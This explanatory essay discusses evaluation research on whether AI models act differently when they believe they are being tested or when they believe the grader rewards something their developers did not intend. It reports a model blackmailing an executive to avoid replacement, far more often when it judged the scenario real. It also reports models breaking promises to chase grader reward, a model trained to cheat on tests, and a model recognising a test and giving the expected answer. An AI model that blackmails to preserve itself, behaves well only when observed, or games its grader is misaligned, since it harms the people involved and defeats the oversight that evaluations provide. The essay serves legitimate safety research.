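An AI system's belief about whether it is being tested matters especially to people who check such systems for safety. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave their model Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the cases where it said the situation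 was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

A model can behave differently in tests and in real life while having the same goal in both. Suppose a model wants to avoid replacement, and blackmail is worth 1 to it if the situation is real and −2 if it is a test, because bad behaviour in a test may lead its developers to retrain it. If t is the probability it assigns to being in a test, the expected value of blackmail is (1 − t) − 2t, or 1 − 3t. With the same utility function, the model will therefore blackmail when t is below a third and behave well when t is above a third.

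Other constant goals would fit too. The model might want to do whatever the person who wrote the situation expects, and think that someone writing a test expects good behaviour. Or it might want the approval of anyone who is checking its work. These goals would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so it matters which is right, but the two percentages aren't enough to tell them apart. The percentages also don't show that the belief caused the difference. The researchers didn't choose what the model would conclude, and reasoning that was already leading towards blackmail might also have made the situation seem real.

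An experimenter can avoid this last problem by setting the belief directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for a related belief, about what earns reward from the model's grader (the automated process that scores its answers). A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will act the same as one whose goal is a high score whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore led the model to believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

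The researchers further trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They trained the models on these claims instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. In one transcript they chose as an example, gpt-5.5 recognised a test and gave the answer it thought was expected.

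Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 model from two stages of training broke the promise. Neither version had received safety training.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
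| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two later copies began as the same model, so the simplest explanation of the 78-point difference is that they have the same goal and different beliefs. Someone who saw only the second copy would probably have called it honest.

Comparing the rows gives more evidence about the model's goals. The same change in belief had a much larger effect later in training, which suggests that the model had come to care more about the grader. The later version might instead have absorbed the documents more thoroughly. But on coding tasks, the researchers also varied what the documents implied about users and developers. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew during training on these tasks, while the effect of the other beliefs changed little. This is evidence against the second explanation, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

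Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. Changing this model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the method could pick out a model with a known tendency to cheat.

Even this doesn't establish a model's ultimate goal. It might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or only to prevent its developers from changing it. A model with either goal would follow the grader in every test described here. To tell which goal it has, researchers would have to convince the model that the grader's verdict could no longer affect what happens to it, then see whether it still sought the grader's approval.
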